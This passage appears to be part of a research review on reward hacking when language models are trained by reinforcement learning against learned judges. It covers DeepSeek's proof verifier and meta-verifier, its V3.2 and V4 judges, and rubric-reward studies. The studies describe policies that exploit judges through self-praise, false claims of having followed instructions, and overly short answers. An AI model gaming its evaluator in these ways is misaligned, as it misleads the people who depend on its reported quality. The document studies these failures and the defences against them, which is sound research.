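The written reasoning may also have little to do with the score. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained judges to compare two responses on several criteria and then pick a winner. Rewarding only the right winner raised accuracy in picking winners from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered accuracy on the individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. Also rewarding correct verdicts on the criteria and guiding the judge with reference rubrics raised both figures, to 76.7% and 65.8%.

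DeepSeek-GRM's training reward also depended only on the final scores. The model may not have the same fault, since Chen and colleagues tested smaller judges with a different format. But if a judge's verdict really depends on length or style, a policy can exploit that even when the critique looks sensible.

### Grading proofs without an answer key

In November 2025 DeepSeek returned to mathematical proofs, which it had left out of R1's training. Shao and colleagues explain that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and often accept incorrect proofs when asked to check them. So they trained a verifier and then used its score to reward a prover, the policy that writes the proofs.

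The verifier receives the problem, the proof and a grading rubric, but no reference solution. It gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. DeepSeek built the system in five steps:

1. It collected 17,503 competition problems and had an existing model write and refine proofs. Mathematicians then scored a random sample of these proofs.
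2. It trained the verifier by reinforcement learning to list a proof's problems and then give a score. The reward was 1 minus the gap between the verifier's score and the expert's, or zero if the output had the wrong format.
3. It trained a check on the verifier. So far, a verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. Mathematicians therefore graded the verifier's analyses, and DeepSeek used their grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade.
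4. It trained the prover with the verifier's score as the main reward.
5. It labeled the prover's new proofs, retrained the verifier on them and repeated the cycle.

The check in step 3 raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 on held-out proofs, without making its scores less accurate. However, the meta-verifier rated that quality, and training had rewarded the verifier for high ratings from that same model, so new grades from mathematicians would have been better evidence.

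The prover has to write a proof and then assess it. If the output follows the required format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the prover's own score, and m is the grade for the reasons in its self-assessment. With full marks for those reasons, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
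| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a proof is bad, the prover receives a reward of 0.24 if it rates the proof as flawed and zero if it rates it as correct. This addresses a problem Shao and colleagues had seen, in which provers rated their proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

But the formula measures honesty by agreement with the verifier. If the verifier wrongly accepts a proof with a fatal flaw, a prover that also misses the flaw receives 1.00, while one that identifies it and scores its own proof 0 receives at most 0.76. The self-assessment therefore doesn't protect against the verifier's mistakes, and may even train the prover to repeat them.

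The main protection is to retrain the verifier, which DeepSeek had said would take too many resources for R1. At first, mathematicians labeled the new proofs with help from the verifier's analyses. DeepSeek later automated the labeling by having the verifier analyze each proof several times and the meta-verifier check every analysis that reports a problem. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score pass the check, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, the proof gets a 1. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. Automatic labels replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment.

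Repeating the analysis makes these labels more reliable than a single verdict. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, at least one of 16 independent analyses will find it 97% of the time. But if the verifier never detects one kind of flaw, every proof containing it gets a 1, and retraining on those labels reinforces the error.

The final results are still impressive, and the prover could not have achieved them only by learning to fool its verifier, because mathematicians graded them independently. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90.

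But those scores came from a very large search. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs, analyzed each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The scores therefore partly reflect how well the verifier chooses among finished proofs, which DeepSeek already considered a good use of learned scorers at the time of R1. Shao and colleagues don't compare the verifier's scores with expert scores over the course of training, and they give the length of training in rounds, not steps. The results show that a learned judge without a reference solution can train a strong prover, but they don't show how close the prover came to exploiting the judge.

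### From hundreds of steps to thousands

A month later, DeepSeek used a learned reward model in a much longer run. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single reinforcement learning stage that combined reasoning, agent tasks (in which the model uses tools such as a search engine) and general requests. Rules scored the reasoning and agent tasks, and a generative reward model scored the general requests using a separate rubric for each prompt. The stage lasted thousands of steps, whereas R1 was trained with preference models for 400.

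Besides using a better reward model, DeepSeek changed several other things that could also have made longer training possible. One was the mixture of tasks, which DeepSeek said it combined to avoid the forgetting that often occurs when one kind of training follows another. Forgetting may also have helped limit R1's preference training.

GRPO had also changed by V3.2. An answer's advantage is now its reward minus the group's average, without division by the standard deviation. An answer that scores 0.04 more than the other three in its group gets an advantage of 0.03 instead of 1.73, so small biases in the judge's scores have much less effect on the policy. The change probably works as a defense against reward hacking, though DeepSeek doesn't present it as one.

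DeepSeek also set the strength of the KL penalty separately for different subjects. It found that training on mathematics could give better results with a weak penalty or none, so general requests may have had a stronger one.

Alongside the new judge, DeepSeek also used rules for more tasks. It generated 1,827 artificial environments with 4,417 tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. One task asks for a three-day trip that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant and keeps to spending limits that depend on the hotel's price. A travel plan would ordinarily need a judge, but a program can check these conditions.

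*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) extends the use of learned judges. DeepSeek stopped using scalar reward models and had the policy itself judge responses against rubrics on tasks that are hard to verify. It used reinforcement learning to train the policy's judging and answering together. Rules and test cases could still handle tasks that are easy to verify. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as "highly robust" and says the method needs few human annotations, but gives no measurements of robustness.

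A judge that shares the policy's weights changes whenever the policy does, so it can't fall behind as a frozen model can. But the two may share mistakes. If the model has learned something false about medicine, it may include the claim in an answer and then approve it as the judge. Rentschler and Roberts saw accuracy collapse when a model's judgments of its own answers were the only reward. DeepSeek also trained V4's judge on human annotations, which should make it safer, but doesn't say how many it used.

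*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) provides some outside evidence about how well V4 judges. In its test, the smaller V4-Flash wrote rubrics and applied them to 41,388 pairs of responses with known preferences. It ranked about 20% of the pairs in the wrong order and tied another 5%. Some of the labels were probably wrong, and the test measured accuracy on fixed responses, but the results still leave plenty of disagreement for training to exploit.

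V4's final model was also trained less directly on the learned reward. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists by reinforcement learning. It then trained one model to match the output probabilities of more than ten such specialists on text that the model itself generated. The final model can inherit bad behavior from a specialist, but this stage doesn't reward it for finding new ways to get high scores from a judge.

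| Judge | What it receives | What checks it | Time spent training a policy | Hacking reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Question and responses | Preference labels; a second model filters its critiques | None | Not tested |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 verifier | Problem, proof and grading rubric | Expert scores, the meta-verifier and later automatic labels | Several rounds | Risk of invented flaws; provers overrating their own proofs |
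| V3.2 judge | Response and a rubric for the prompt | Not described | Part of a run lasting thousands of steps | None |
| V4 judge | Response and rubric | Training on its judgments, with a few human annotations | Not given | None |

"None" in the last column is weak evidence, because neither paper describes a test that would have detected hacking by the policy.

### Mixed rewards at other laboratories

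Other developers, like DeepSeek, combine rules with learned judges. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, Qwen3 and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have built rubric-like criteria into training or data preparation. It adds that developers often only partly document these practices.

Huawei gives a fuller account of its method for questions about images. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, choose a method of checking for each criterion. If a criterion asks for a particular time, for example, a language model finds the time stated in the response and a program compares it with the correct one. A language model judges criteria that a program can't check, such as whether a description means the same as a reference text.

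Yu and colleagues also withhold some inputs from these models. The model that extracts the time doesn't receive the correct time, because it might copy that instead of reading the response. The judge doesn't receive the image, because it might work out the answer itself and credit the response for something it doesn't contain. This precaution is sensible, since some judges with reference answers have accepted near-empty responses when they were also given the question. Failing an essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero, so a policy can't make up for a wrong answer with good presentation.

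On three training sets, this method beat training with answer checks alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. Each run lasted 1,000 steps with no KL penalty, well beyond R1's 400 steps with preference rewards. But Yu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and reported the one with the best benchmark average, so the results don't show that the policy hadn't degraded by step 1,000. They did this because the models overfit late in training, and the overfitting was worse with answer checks alone. So a purely rule-based reward doesn't always allow longer training.

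### Tests of rubric rewards

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a better judge delays exploitation. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit and asked three frontier models from different companies whether it deserved that credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

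| Measure | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the three models before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Wrong share of new credits, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong share of new credits, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark | Peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then fell | 0.316 at the last checkpoint, still rising |

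This is good evidence for the objection. With the weak judge, exploitation grew as DeepSeek had feared, but with the strong judge it stayed roughly constant. The difference was also larger than the judges' initial accuracy would suggest. Before training, the weak judge wrongly accepted about twice as many criteria on medical answers as the strong one, but across all the training runs it wrongly gave credit about seven times as often. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge at about the same rate.

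Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, left a required point unstated, or merely discussed the right topic. A stronger judge made these mistakes less often but still made all three kinds.

Even a perfect judge can only enforce what the rubric contains. Mahmoud and colleagues had strong models compare responses from before and after training, and the models preferred the trained policy's responses when given the rubric but the earlier ones when judging without it. The trained policy's answers covered more of the required points, but they were less accurate, concise and relevant. The models that judged without a rubric have their own biases, so human raters might disagree with them. But the rubric rewarded the policy for including things, which is an obvious incentive to include too much.

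*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a policy takes to find a known flaw in its reward. The researchers added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a response had a particular feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The policy began exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478 in six of eight settings, and never did in the other two. Exploitation usually started sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, probably because training reinforced it along with the good answers.

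The bonus was large, so real flaws may take longer to matter. But three of the six exploits began after step 300, so a short run can look fine only because it ended before the policy began exploiting the flaw. A run of 400 steps, like R1's, would have avoided some of these exploits, but not the early ones.

Some of the damage was also hard to see on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark. After training on instruction-following tasks, the policy that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's AI judge gave higher scores to answers that used some of the same tricks. This adds to the doubts about R1's gains on Arena-Hard.

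Liu and Wang compared several rubric-based reward models and again found that accuracy was a poor guide to how well a reward model holds up during training. The most accurate of the models that compare responses in pairs produced a policy that simply stated it had followed the instructions, and that policy did worse on IF-Eval than before training. Their own judge moves part of the learned reward back toward rules. It can run short programs to check word counts and formats, so claiming to have written 200 words doesn't help a policy that wrote 300.

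A policy can learn to exploit a judge almost immediately. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), which used a judge to penalize unsupported claims, reports that in early runs one model's answers shrank sharply within a few steps, because saying less was the safest way to avoid such claims. The researchers then added an automatic penalty for answers that were too short.

Other groups change the rubric instead of the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the policy can't rely on the same criteria each time. It scores all answers to a question with the same reduced rubric, which keeps their scores comparable. Removing 30 to 50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins, on the grounds that earlier methods leave them in place. This work suggests that researchers don't think longer reasoning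 and explicit criteria are enough.

### Which features delay exploitation

The evidence for using a stronger judge is good but incomplete. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a stronger judge kept exploitation from growing, at least for the length of their runs. But fine-tuning also made Huang and colleagues' verifier more accurate, and a policy then learned to fool it with single characters. The difference may be that the successful judge was a large general-purpose model, while the ones that failed were small models trained specifically to give the right verdict. Such training may improve accuracy on ordinary responses without improving the judge's handling of strange ones. There are too few cases to be confident about this.

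The evidence for having a judge reason before scoring is weaker. Reasoning helps on difficult questions, and grading proofs would hardly be possible without it. But xVerify gave its verdicts without reasoning and held up during training, while other judges reasoned at length and still accepted empty answers. Checking the judge's reasoning, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier does, seems to matter more for resisting reward hacking.

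Rubrics make some mistakes easier to find and fix, because a person can read the criterion that a policy exploited. They also create a new way to fail, because the policy isn't rewarded for anything the rubric omits.

Continually updating the reward model looks more promising, provided the policy can't influence the source of the new labels. PRIME's updated reward model improved while a frozen one got worse, but an answer checker supplied the updated model's labels. Mathematicians supplied the labels for DeepSeek's proof verifier in the early rounds. Once the verifier and meta-verifier take over the labeling, updating still corrects their occasional mistakes, but it can't be relied on to correct the ones they make consistently.

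Ground truth remains the most dependable protection when it covers what the developer wants. This fits DeepSeek's choice to keep using rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks in V3.2, even though V3.2 had a better judge than R1.

None of these reports shows a learned judge without ground truth staying reliable for thousands of steps. V3.2 comes closest, because DeepSeek combined general requests with reasoning in a run of that length and released a strong model at the end. That makes a severe collapse unlikely. But DeepSeek doesn't disclose how many of the training prompts were general or compare the judge's scores with any independent measure during training. Everything it reports would be consistent with a milder problem, in which answers slowly became longer and less accurate while the judge's scores rose. To rule that out, DeepSeek would need people to compare answers from early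 and late checkpoints without knowing which was which.
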